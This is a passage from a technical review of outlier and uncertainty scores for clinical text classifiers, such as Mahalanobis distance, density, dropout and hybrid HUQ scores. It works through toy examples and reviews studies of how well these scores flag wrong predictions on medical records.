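The closest evidence from medicine comes from exam questions. In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) adapted the language model Llama2-7B to MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small extra matrices inside its layers. They compared the last layer with a representation that joins the outputs of these matrices from every layer.

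| Outside questions | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LoRA outputs from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.428 | 0.814 |
| Anatomy | 0.312 | 0.733 |
| Computer science | 0.997 | 0.996 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the outside questions looked more typical than the test questions from MedMCQA. The last layer worked well enough for detecting computer science questions but did worse than chance on questions from a slightly different medical exam. The improvement with the LoRA outputs can't be credited to depth alone, because they are also a different kind of representation, one that comes only from the medical training. Using them hardly helped to find mistakes. For separating wrong answers from right ones on MedMCQA, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.528 with the last layer and 0.531 with the LoRA outputs.

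### One token or an average over tokens

Analysts of BERT-type models often measure only the classification token's vector, which fine-tuning adapts to the task. They can instead average the vectors of all the tokens, an approach that *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) recommends for models that generate text.

Uppaal and colleagues got almost identical results with or without averaging when they tested newsgroup posts against other datasets. The choice mattered more in tests by Chen and colleagues. In their pre-trained model, averaging cut the share of texts from unseen classes that were wrongly accepted from 70.7% to 56.4%, and averaging over the first and last layers together cut it to 47.5%. But for texts with an unusual source or style, averaging raised the share wrongly accepted from 29.9% to about 36%. *Holistic Sentence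 Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) averaged over both tokens and middle layers in a fine-tuned model and found that the result kept more general information about the language of the text.

Averaging a text's token representations can also erase what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which every text has two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In ordinary texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In foreign texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The foreign tokens are far from the ordinary ones, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

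Token deviations are unlikely to cancel so neatly in real reports, where dilution is probably the more common problem. If five tokens in a report of 471 each lie 10 units from where they would normally be, all in the same direction, the average moves by only about 0.1. A single strange sentence in a long, otherwise routine report could therefore easily go undetected.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. It learns a set of directions from ordinary texts, and for each direction it gives more weight to the tokens that match it. In the toy example, the learned point settles near one of the two places where ordinary tokens lie, and outside texts have no tokens there. Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news, using four other collections as outside texts. Mahalanobis distance on plain averages wrongly accepted 39.7% of the outside texts, compared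 with 27.8% for the best competing method and 4.7% for AP-OOD.

The gains were much smaller for a model that translates English into French. AP-OOD still wrongly accepted 61.6% of medical texts, compared with 67.1% for Mahalanobis distance on plain averages, so the plain average was only part of the problem.

A simpler option is to score first and average afterwards. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a distance for each generated token at each layer and then averages the distances. This avoids the cancellation in the toy example, because a distance can't be negative. Averaging still dilutes the effect of a single odd phrase, so an analyst could also look at the largest token scores.

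### All dimensions or a few components

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much ordinary cases vary along them, which is a poor guide to where an unusual case will differ. Suppose a set of reports varies along three components with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 0.1. The first two account for more than 99.9% of the variance. A new report lies at 3, −2 and 1.5. It is well within the normal range on the first two components but 15 standard deviations from the mean on the third, so an analyst who keeps only the first two will not see that it is unusual.

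Hsu's scatterplots of the first two components carry this risk.

Residual-direction scoring focuses on what such a plot leaves out. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained a small network to compress and rebuild the representations of ordinary medical images. The residual is the difference between the original and rebuilt representations. Their score measures each part of the residual relative to its usual spread, so a small deviation counts heavily in a direction where ordinary images hardly deviate.

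In a comparison of tissue images with images of breast cells, the deviations did concentrate in the low-variance directions. The ratio of outside to ordinary deviation was 1.64 times larger there than in the directions with most of the variance. Over five tests on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin lesions, MaRS averaged an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.853 for a recent version of Mahalanobis distance on the full representation and 0.816 for the plain length of the residual. Weighting the directions therefore mattered more than using residuals. On skin lesions, even MaRS scored only 0.592.

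Keeping every direction catches some foreign reports that dropping components would hide, but it also flags some harmless ones. With few training reports, the estimated spread in the low-variance directions is unreliable, and a score that divides by it can turn noise into outliers. Many of these directions also don't affect the classifier's answer, so a new reporting template could push every report far out along one of them while the classifier still identified the grades correctly.

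Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found no setting that suited every image classifier. Keeping only the main components improved many scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, choosing the components separately for each predicted class worked better, and scores based on residuals or reconstruction were among the best at detecting out-of-distribution images. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images on both types of network. If that result carries over to text, a hospital that mainly wants to catch errors should compare any distance score with plain softmax confidence before putting much effort into choosing a representation.

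## Calculating outlier scores

The chosen representation gives one vector for the new report and one for each training report. A representation score measures how far the new vector lies from the training vectors, while a prediction score measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, based on its output probabilities. The same report can score high on one and low on the other.

### Two classes and three reports

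Suppose the representation has two numbers instead of 768, and the model chooses between two equally common labels, A and B. Reports with label A scatter around (0, 0) and reports with label B around (10, 0). Each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 4 in the first direction, 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so each class forms an ellipse four times as wide as it is tall.

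Three new reports arrive:

- Case 1, the halfway report, is at (5, 0), exactly between the two centres.
- Case 2, the stray report, is at (0, 2), directly above the centre of A.
- Case 3, the misplaced report, is at (9.8, 0.1), almost on the centre of B, although its true label is A. The earlier report with swapped Gleason grades could look like this.

### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

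Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the usual form of this score. For a representation $h$, the squared distance to class $k$ is

$$D_k^2(h) = (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)$$

and the outlier score is the smallest $D_k^2$ over all classes. Here $\mu_k$ is the average representation of the training reports with label $k$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the reports vary around their own class centres in each direction and how the directions vary together. All classes share one $\Sigma$.

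When the directions are uncorrelated, the formula squares the offset in each direction, divides it by the variance in that direction, and adds the results. The halfway report has a squared distance of 25/4 = 6.25 from both centres. The stray report's squared distance is 4/0.25 = 16 from A and 41 from B, so its score is 16. The misplaced report's squared distance from B is 0.04/4 + 0.01/0.25 = 0.05.

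Euclidean distance ranks the halfway report as the greater outlier, because it is 5 units from either centre and the stray report is only 2 units from A. Mahalanobis distance reverses this ranking because it accounts for how much reports vary in each direction. They vary far more in the first direction, so 5 units there is 2.5 standard deviations, while 2 units in the second direction is 4 standard deviations. In an image test by Lee's team, Mahalanobis distance detected foreign images better than Euclidean distance did.

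Calculating the score requires the training reports and their labels. The software passes once through the training set to get the centres and the covariance matrix, inverts the matrix, and can then discard the individual vectors. Scoring a report then takes a few multiplications on a vector that the classifier has already computed. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for language models, rates the method as needing little computing and memory, with access to the training data as the main requirement. A hospital that bought a model without its training reports would have to use its own labelled reports as the reference set.

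The covariance matrix is the least reliable part of the calculation. With 768 dimensions it has 295,296 different entries, and the prostate study had only about 2,060 training reports to estimate them from. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a separate matrix to each class in BERT and RoBERTa. The variance in the narrowest directions was around $10^{-12}$, so small that a rounding error could produce an enormous distance.

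One remedy is to reduce the representation to its main components first. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues, 2023) keeps enough components to cover 95% of the variance. But in the small example, keeping one component would move the stray report onto the centre of A and give it a score of zero.

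Sharing one matrix is also a problem when classes have different numbers of reports, because the shared matrix is an average of the class matrices weighted by class size. For the prostate reports, it would mostly describe the spread of primary grade 3. If grade-5 reports naturally vary more, too many of them will look like outliers.

### What the chi-squared cut-off assumes

If a class is Gaussian, the squared distances of its members from its centre follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has dimensions. With two dimensions, 99% of a class's ordinary reports have a squared distance below 9.21. The stray report has a squared distance of 16, well above this cut-off, and only about 3 in 10,000 ordinary reports would lie as far out. The halfway report, at 6.25, is below the cut-off even though the model has no basis for choosing between the labels.

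The cut-off depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, it is about 862, and a squared distance of 16 would place the report implausibly close to the centre.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose class A has the same centre and variances as before but heavier tails, so more of its reports lie far from the centre. If the reports followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, about 3% of ordinary reports would pass 9.21 instead of 1%, giving a clinician three times as many false alarms.

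Venkataramanan and colleagues point out that training a classifier does not make its classes Gaussian. They changed the training to split irregular classes into several clusters that were each closer to Gaussian. Lee's team had a theoretical reason to hope the Gaussian assumption would hold anyway, because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix produce the same form of probabilities as a softmax classifier. But classes of other shapes can also produce softmax probabilities, so a softmax classifier's classes need not be Gaussian.

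Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian assumption on image classifiers. In a Gaussian class with about a thousand dimensions, the vectors should barely vary in length. In the SwinV2 network, their lengths varied greatly within and between classes, and the classes had different spreads. Vectors from another network, on which Mahalanobis distance was already known to work well, came much closer to the Gaussian pattern. Setting a cut-off by counting how many ordinary held-out reports exceed it is therefore safer than taking it from a chi-squared table.

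### Relative and length-normalised distances

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance from the first:

$$\min_k D_k^2(h) - D_0^2(h)$$

To get $D_0^2$, the software fits a single Gaussian to all the training reports, ignoring their labels. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduced this distance because many directions don't help separate the classes. In one image test, foreign images differed from familiar ones in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the many remaining directions hid this difference by adding so much to every distance. In a direction where all classes look alike, the two distances are nearly equal, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

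In the small example, the single Gaussian is centred at (5, 0). Its variance is 29 in the first direction (4 within each class plus 25 from the gap between the centres) and still 0.25 in the second. The halfway report scores 6.25 − 0 = 6.25. The stray report scores 16 − 16.86 = −0.86, the same as a report exactly on the centre of A. The stray report is unusual only in the second direction, which adds 16 to both terms and so cancels out.

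That is a loss only if the direction holds a real warning rather than noise. On the digital-assistant requests of CLINC150, Ren's team raised the AUROC of a pre-trained BERT from 0.755 to 0.920 by using the relative distance. After fine-tuning, the plain distance scored 0.979 and the relative one 0.976. The team attributes this to fine-tuning removing most of the directions that don't separate the classes, which leaves little to cancel. A fine-tuned clinical classifier would probably also gain little from the relative distance, which requires one more covariance matrix.

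Length normalisation addresses the problem that Müller and Hein found with vector lengths. The software divides every vector by its own length, $h/\lVert h \rVert$, before it estimates the centres and the covariance matrix, and does the same to each new vector, so only direction affects the score. Without this step, images with short vectors received low outlier scores whether or not they were familiar, so plain black or single-colour images passed as normal in some networks.

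Müller and Hein compared the two versions on 44 image classifiers, setting the threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, normalisation cut the share of foreign images wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped in all but three classifiers. In two of those three, vector lengths were not a problem to begin with. Normalisation takes almost no extra computation, but these results come from images, so an analyst would first need to check whether vector lengths vary as much in a clinical model.

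Normalisation also discards information. The halfway report at (5, 0) points in the same direction as the centre of B at (10, 0), so the two coincide after normalisation. Class A lies at the origin, so it has no typical direction. The method doesn't suit this example because it needs classes that differ in direction.

### Density and nearest-neighbour scores

Robust density estimation is meant to keep odd training reports from distorting the reference. A few reports with wrong labels can pull a class centre towards them and inflate the covariance matrix, which makes similar reports look ordinary later. Yoo and colleagues first reduced the 768 dimensions to 100 with kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that can follow curved patterns. Then, for each class, they searched for the subset of reports (by default just over half) with the most compact covariance matrix and estimated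 the centre and spread from that subset alone. The score is the Mahalanobis distance computed with these estimates.

They tested the method on adversarial texts, in which a program swaps words until the classifier's prediction changes. On film reviews altered by one such program, a plain Gaussian fit to BERT's representations reached an AUROC of 0.945. Adding kernel PCA raised this to 0.968, and using the compact subset raised it to 0.977. Fitting took about 25 seconds. Altered reviews aren't much like faulty pathology reports, so these figures are mainly evidence that the fitting method matters.

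The method works poorly for rare classes. The prostate training set has only about 60 grade-5 reports, which are too few to determine a covariance matrix in 100 dimensions even if the method keeps all of them. An analyst would have to use far fewer dimensions or a covariance matrix shared across classes. The method may also exclude a small but legitimate group of reports, such as those written on an older form, as contamination.

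Gaussian density scoring, which the DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) method uses, adds up the classes instead of taking the nearest one:

$$-\log \sum_k \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of training reports with label $k$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density with that class's centre and covariance matrix. Density is low for unusual reports, so the minus sign makes their scores high. In the example, the density is 0.0070 for the halfway report, 0.000027 for the stray one and 0.078 for the misplaced one.

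Using a separate covariance matrix for each class allows some classes to vary more than others, but it requires enough reports in every class, as does robust density estimation. Weighting the density by each class's share of the reports creates another problem. If grades 3 and 5 had equal spreads, a typical grade-5 report would have about 1/22 the density of a typical grade-3 report because grade 5 is rarer, so some reports would be flagged only because their label is rare.

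The k-nearest-neighbours score doesn't assume any shape for the classes. The software sorts the training vectors by their distance from the new one and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

The score uses Euclidean distance, often after length normalisation. Without normalisation, it ranks the stray report above the halfway one. With 2,000 training reports from the two example classes and $k = 10$, the tenth-nearest neighbour would be about 0.5 units from the halfway report and about 1.15 from the stray one. The score depends on how empty a report's surroundings are, and the halfway point is less empty because the tails of both A and B reach it.

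The nearest-neighbour method must store every training vector. This takes little space for 2,000 reports, but a million 768-number vectors take about 3 gigabytes, and a hospital may not want to store something derived from each patient's record. The choice of $k$ also matters. With 60 grade-5 training reports and $k = 100$, at least 40 of any report's 100 neighbours must come from other grades, so every grade-5 report looks isolated. In Müller and Hein's comparison, nearest neighbours wrongly accepted 48.9% of foreign images on average, more than plain Mahalanobis distance did.

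These rankings change from one network to the next. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict the best scores for a new image classifier from the geometry of its training representations, such as how tightly each class clusters. They learned the rule on one type of network and applied it to another. The predicted shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the best possible choice than always using the strongest single score did. Nobody appears to have tried this on clinical text, but it would suit a hospital that has no examples of the outliers it wants to find.

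### Scores from the predicted probabilities

Softmax confidence is the cheapest score, since the classifier has already computed the probabilities. The analyst only has to subtract the largest from one, so that the score rises with doubt:

$$1 - \max_k p_k$$

For the two example classes, the probability of A depends only on the difference between the two squared distances:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(D_A^2 - D_B^2)/2}}$$

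The halfway report is equally distant from both classes, so each label has a probability of 0.5. The stray report is far from both classes, at distances of 16 from A and 41 from B, but a softmax classifier uses only the difference between the two distances and gives A a probability of 0.999996. Mahalanobis scoring instead uses the smaller distance, 16.

The exponential function worsens the problem by turning a moderate difference between logits into a near-certain probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

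Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two labels, entropy and confidence always rank reports in the same order, but with three the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have 1.5 bits, although the confidence is 0.50 in both cases. If the labels are Gleason grades, the first set of probabilities is split evenly between two grades, while the second leaves all three possible. The choice between entropy and confidence rarely matters much in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a measure similar to entropy, and its results closely followed those of confidence.

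Monte Carlo dropout measures whether slightly different versions of the model would give the same answer. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the model from relying too much on any one of them. Software normally turns it off for predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout it stays on, and the software runs the same report through the model $T$ times, with different units off each time. If $p^{(t)}$ is the result of run $t$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all runs, there are three common ways to summarise the runs:

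- one minus the largest average probability, $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$
- the variance of each label's probability across runs, averaged over the labels
- the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p^{(t)})$

The last of these isolates disagreement between runs. Suppose that in five runs, dropout moves the boundary between A and B to 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4 along the first direction. The halfway report then gets probabilities for B of 0.73, 0.62, 0.50, 0.38 and 0.27. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the disagreement score is only 0.08 bits. Most runs give probabilities fairly close to 0.5, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the report's ambiguity and much less from differences between the runs. The other two reports are so far from the boundary that all five runs agree with near certainty.

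In a real network, dropout can also tilt the boundary, so a report far out in an unusual direction might change sides in some runs, though the tilt would have to be very large. Venkataramanan and colleagues cite earlier findings that Monte Carlo dropout tends to be overconfident. The method also multiplies the computation by the number of runs, which was ten in their comparison. Because each run is random, scoring the same report twice can give different results.

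In the table below, higher values mean more unusual or more doubtful.

| Score | Halfway report | Stray report | Misplaced report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to nearest centre | 5 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 6.25 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 6.25 | −0.86 | −0.78 |
| Gaussian density score | 4.96 | 10.53 | 2.56 |
| Distance to tenth neighbour | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
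| One minus softmax confidence | 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.000006 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |
| Dropout disagreement, in bits | 0.08 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

No score in the table flags the misplaced report, the only one of the three that the model certainly gets wrong. Under the example's assumptions, only about six in a million reports at that position have label A.

### Combining distance and confidence

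The halfway and stray reports are a reason to use both kinds of score. If the raw scores were added, the distance would dominate the sum, because a squared distance can run into the hundreds while one minus the confidence never exceeds 1. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a method called HUQ, which replaces each score with its rank in a reference set.

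HUQ starts with a distance score $d$ and a softmax score $s$ for the new report. Let $R(\cdot, D)$ be a score's rank in the whole reference set $D$, counting upwards from the least unusual, and let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the reference reports whose distance is no greater than a limit $\delta_{\min}$. Then

$$U = \begin{cases} R(s, D_{\text{in}}) & \text{if } d \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } s \le \delta_{\max} \\ R(s, D) & \text{if } d \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } s > \delta_{\max} \\ (1-\alpha)\,R(d, D) + \alpha\,R(s, D) & \text{if } d > \delta_{\min} \end{cases}$$

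If a report is close to the training data and the model is confident, HUQ ranks the report's softmax score only among other close reports, which keeps the result low. If the report is close but the model is very uncertain, HUQ ranks the score among all reports, so the result is high. All other reports get a weighted average of their softmax rank and their rank by distance from the training data. The softmax rank keeps some weight because models often classify unfamiliar text sensibly.

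Suppose there are 1,000 reference reports from the two example classes, with $\delta_{\min}$ set to include the closest 10%, $\delta_{\max}$ set to exclude the most undecided 5%, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The halfway report ranks about 960th for distance and 1,000th for softmax doubt, which averages to 980. The stray report ranks 1,000th and 500th, which averages to 750. The misplaced report is among the closest 10%, and its softmax doubt ranks about 64th within that group of 100, so its final score is 64. HUQ raises the halfway report's score and keeps the stray report's fairly high, but it cannot flag a report when neither distance nor softmax doubt is high.

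The example also shows that a close report's outlier score jumps from at most 100 to at least 950 when its softmax score rises above $\delta_{\max}$.

The weight $\alpha$ matters most. HUQ ranks the stray report above the halfway one when $\alpha$ is zero, but below it when $\alpha$ is above about 0.07. The right value depends on whether the model's mistakes come mainly from unfamiliar reports or from ambiguous ones, which nobody can know without looking at mistakes. The 2023 team therefore set aside 20% of the labelled training texts and tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, together with several values of both limits. They kept the combination that best ranked wrong predictions above right ones. Across eight general text datasets, the chosen $\alpha$ for one model ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, so a value chosen for another task could be far off.

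The extra computing time is small enough to be practical. HUQ took 3 to 7% longer than a plain prediction on seven of the datasets and 19% longer on the eighth, while using five separately trained models took about five times as long.

HUQ helped least where the test texts differed most from the training texts. When a simple classifier couldn't tell the two sets apart, HUQ improved on the better of the two scores it combines by up to 11%, but on Amazon reviews, where the classifier often could, the gain was 0.3%. The team's explanation is that errors on such data come mostly from unfamiliar texts, which a distance score handles well alone. But on the Amazon reviews, the distance-type scores ranked errors much worse than softmax confidence did, which doesn't fit that explanation. Whatever the reason, a hospital whose reports are changing shouldn't rely on the combination.

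Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) later introduced a revised version, HUQ-2, in their study of medical text. It also combines the ranks of a distance score and a softmax score, and still needs labelled validation data.

That requirement is hard to meet because the analyst learns about the best settings mainly from wrong predictions. The prostate study had about 520 reports in its validation set. If a classifier got 95% of them right, the analyst would have only about 26 errors from which to choose $\alpha$ and both limits, and a few unusual mistakes could easily change the result.

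## Whether flagged predictions are wrong more often

An outlier score helps catch errors only if the cases it ranks as most unusual are wrong more often than the others. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the broadest test of this on medical text, comparing distance, confidence, dropout and hybrid scores on eight datasets. On the three large datasets, plain Mahalanobis distance was no better than softmax confidence at identifying errors when predictions could be withheld for up to half of the cases, and on one of the three it was slightly worse than chance.

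### How the test worked

The mortality task used 260,195 records from MIMIC-III, and the model had to predict from the text whether the patient would die. The outpatient task used 9 million visit records from a large European city, each with one of 363 diagnosis codes. The medical coding task used 115,250 records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The model had to assign whichever of the 50 most common diagnosis codes applied, about five per record.

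The team fine-tuned a separate encoder, a model that classifies text but doesn't write it, for each task. They used GatorTron for mortality and two versions of Longformer, which accepts longer texts, for the other tasks. During tuning, 84% of the mortality model's predictions were correct, as were 72% of the outpatient model's. The coding model reached a micro F1 of 0.61, which is a single F1 score calculated from the pooled decisions on all 50 codes.

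To test a score, the team sorted the predictions by it, removed them starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the accuracy of those that remained. They averaged this accuracy up to the point where half the predictions were gone, because few users would want to hand back more than that. If $A$ is the average, the normalised result is

$$\frac{A - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

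Here $A_{\text{random}}$ is the average when the model hands back cases at random, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the average when it hands back every wrong prediction before any right one. A result of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is ideal. A negative result means that using the score removes right predictions more readily than wrong ones. For medical coding, micro F1 replaces accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 80% of its predictions right. Removing predictions at random leaves its accuracy at 80%. Ideal removal, which takes out the wrong predictions first, gives an average accuracy of about 96% as the first half of the predictions are removed. A score that averages 86% over the same range has a normalised result of 6/16, or about 0.38. Many of the results below are close to 0.38, so those scores are useful but still far from ideal.

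### Distance against confidence

| Score | Mortality | Outpatient diagnosis | Medical coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian density (DDU) | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Robust density | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Dropout, average probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Dropout, variance | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| HUQ with robust density | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
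| HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

On mortality and medical coding, the scores for Mahalanobis distance and confidence differ by 0.01, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs. They differ much more on outpatient diagnosis, where a clinic that reviewed the visits with the largest distances would have found slightly fewer errors than by picking visits at random.

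Distance does better on medical coding when any share of the cases can be removed, not just up to half. Over that full range, distance scored 0.24 and confidence scored 0.10. The team consider the full range less informative because few records remain at high removal rates.

Robust density estimation beat plain distance on mortality and outpatient diagnosis but did worse on medical coding. Dropout had the best result on mortality, but it requires 20 passes through the model for each record, and every version of it was worse than random on medical coding.

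The hybrid scores were the most dependable. HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis distance improved on confidence by 0.09 on both mortality and medical coding. It matched confidence on outpatient diagnosis, even though the distance score it includes was useless there. HUQ with robust density did best on outpatient visits, raising accuracy by 15% when the model abstained on the most uncertain 40%. The team trained the outpatient model only once, so it is unclear whether its lead over dropout, 0.47 to 0.44, would hold in a second training run.

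The study's entropy result for mortality, −0.27, looks like a mistake. With two labels, entropy and confidence should give identical results, as they do on the two-label mental-health datasets. Mortality also has two labels, but the study gives 0.38 for confidence. Unless the team calculated entropy from something other than the two probabilities, one of these figures is wrong, probably the one for entropy, since dropout scores built on the same kind of probabilities did well.

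### The small mental-health datasets

The other five datasets contain 190 to 557 records each, and the task is to detect depression or anxiety from essays, social media posts, letters and similar texts. The team trained a Russian biomedical model five times on each dataset and reported the standard deviation across runs, shown here after the ± sign.

On the depression essays, confidence scored 0.53 ± 0.13, robust density 0.55 ± 0.08 and plain Mahalanobis distance 0.10 ± 0.11. On a dataset in which people described a picture, Mahalanobis distance scored higher than confidence, at 0.11 ± 0.17 compared with −0.29 ± 0.15. On letters from the same people, one dropout score was 0.02 ± 0.37, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

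The study concludes that hybrid and density-based methods did best overall on these datasets. The evidence is weak, because most of the gaps between methods are smaller than the variation between runs. The classifiers were also poor. Those for letters and picture descriptions got about 57% right in tuning on a two-label task. A model that has learned so little has no clear structure in its representations to measure distance against, and its probabilities don't mean much either.

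Vazhentsev's team report three limitations. No method they tested can guarantee that a wrong prediction gets a high score, and the hybrid methods need labelled validation data. The study also covers only encoders, not the large language models that now answer medical questions in free text.

### Why the best score changes with the task

Distance scores are useful for catching errors on unfamiliar records, and confidence scores for catching errors on records that fall between labels, so the best score for a model depends on which kind of record it most often gets wrong.

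Unfamiliar visits probably cause few of the errors in outpatient diagnosis. The team fitted the distance scores to 300,000 visits, so most new visits have plenty of similar ones among them. Many of the 363 codes must be close alternatives for the same complaint, and a doctor's choice between two of them can be partly habit. Low confidence flags these visits, but distance doesn't, because they have many neighbours. The study doesn't sort the errors by cause, so this explanation is an inference from the numbers.

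The shape of the classes could also matter. Robust density estimation, which fits each of the 363 codes separately, did better than plain Mahalanobis distance, which uses the same spread for every code. But Gaussian density also fits each code separately and scored 0.00, so unequal spreads can't fully explain the difference.

In medical coding, a single score for a record covers 50 separate yes-or-no decisions. The model may predict four codes with high confidence and a fifth with low confidence, so withholding the whole record also discards the four confident predictions. When the team let the model withhold individual codes instead, accuracy rose much more than with any whole-record score. Micro F1 also improved when the model withheld about 10% of its decisions, but dropped sharply at higher rates. The team attributes the drop to poorly calibrated probabilities for some codes, which cause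 a common threshold to discard too many correct positives.

The use of F1 may also explain why dropout failed on this task, though the study doesn't test this. Records with many codes give the model's predictions more chances to vary, so dropout would tend to flag those records first. If they also contain most of the codes the model correctly finds, removing them lowers F1 even when the remaining records contain fewer mistakes.

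Distance is well suited to catching false alarms in cough detection. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a system that detects coughs in audio recordings and measures how far each detected sound lies from reference coughs. False alarms had an average Mahalanobis distance of 63.4, compared with 44.7 for real coughs, and distance separated the two with an AUROC of 0.86. A false alarm is by definition a sound that isn't a cough, so being wrong is nearly the same as being unlike the reference cases. When a Gleason classifier answers 3 instead of 4, the prostate report is usually still an ordinary one, so distance is less likely to reveal the error.

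### Other clinical tests of selective prediction

Few clinical studies since then use representations to decide which predictions to leave to a doctor. The clearest example is *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026), which classified patients at a hospital near Madrid by whether their notes suggested HIV infection. The system classifies only patients who pass two checks. The first uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 99%. If the set contains both labels or neither, the case goes to a doctor. The second check limits the Mahalanobis distance from the patient's representation to the nearest of several centres for the predicted label.

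With ten models voting together, the F2 score, which penalises missed cases more than false alarms, was 0.821 when the system made a prediction for every patient and 0.982 on the 68% of patients it did not defer. The deferred patients therefore accounted for most of the serious mistakes, although they also included a third of all the patients under suspicion.

Distance probably contributed little to that result. The distance limit is the 99th percentile for correctly classified validation patients, so only about 1% of them exceed it. Unless the test patients were very different, most of the deferred third must have failed the conformal check, which uses only the output probabilities. Replacing the ensemble with a single model and a distance-based uncertainty estimate gave an F2 of 0.966 on 71% of patients, and dropout gave 0.973 on 70%.

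An "error" in this study also means a disagreement with what the doctor did, because a patient counted as under suspicion if a doctor had ordered an HIV test and the record included a condition that warrants one. Some of these errors could involve patients the doctor should have tested.

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses representations to train the classifier but not to score its predictions. For each hospital note in MIMIC-IV, the method finds the training notes with the nearest representations and calculates the proportion of those patients who had the outcome. Training then pulls the predicted risk towards that proportion, most strongly where the neighbours' outcomes are mixed. A separate training term penalises confident mistakes. Once the classifier is in use, the uncertainty score is the entropy of its output.

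The team measured the average error rate across all levels of deferral. For death within seven days of discharge, it fell from 0.008 with ordinary training to 0.002 with CURA, and for death within 30 days it fell from 0.024 to 0.009. It also fell on the other three tasks, but for intensive care stays of more than a day, the difference was smaller than the variation between test folds. In four of the five tasks, CURA also reduced false reassurance, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model confidently rated low-risk.

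The penalty on confident mistakes produced most of the seven-day gain, reducing the error rate to 0.003 by itself. The term that uses neighbouring notes reduced it only to 0.007. These results therefore support training a model to be less confident when it is wrong more strongly than they support examining its representations.

The results are also harder to interpret because only 0.88% of patients died within seven days. A program that predicted survival for everyone would have an error rate of about 0.9% at any level of deferral, and the ordinary model was barely better. When nearly all predicted risks are below 50%, entropy rises with risk, so the patients the model defers to a doctor are mostly those it rates as most likely to die. It makes sense for a doctor to review these patients, but the hospital could get nearly the same list by sorting patients by predicted risk.

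Selective prediction can also appear to make a model worse. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions from intensive-care measurements and chest X-rays in the MIMIC collections. The models didn't read any text, and only output entropy determined which cases they deferred. The main model had an average AUROC of 0.739 when it made predictions for every patient. Averaged over different levels of deferral, its AUROC was 0.705 for the patients it kept.

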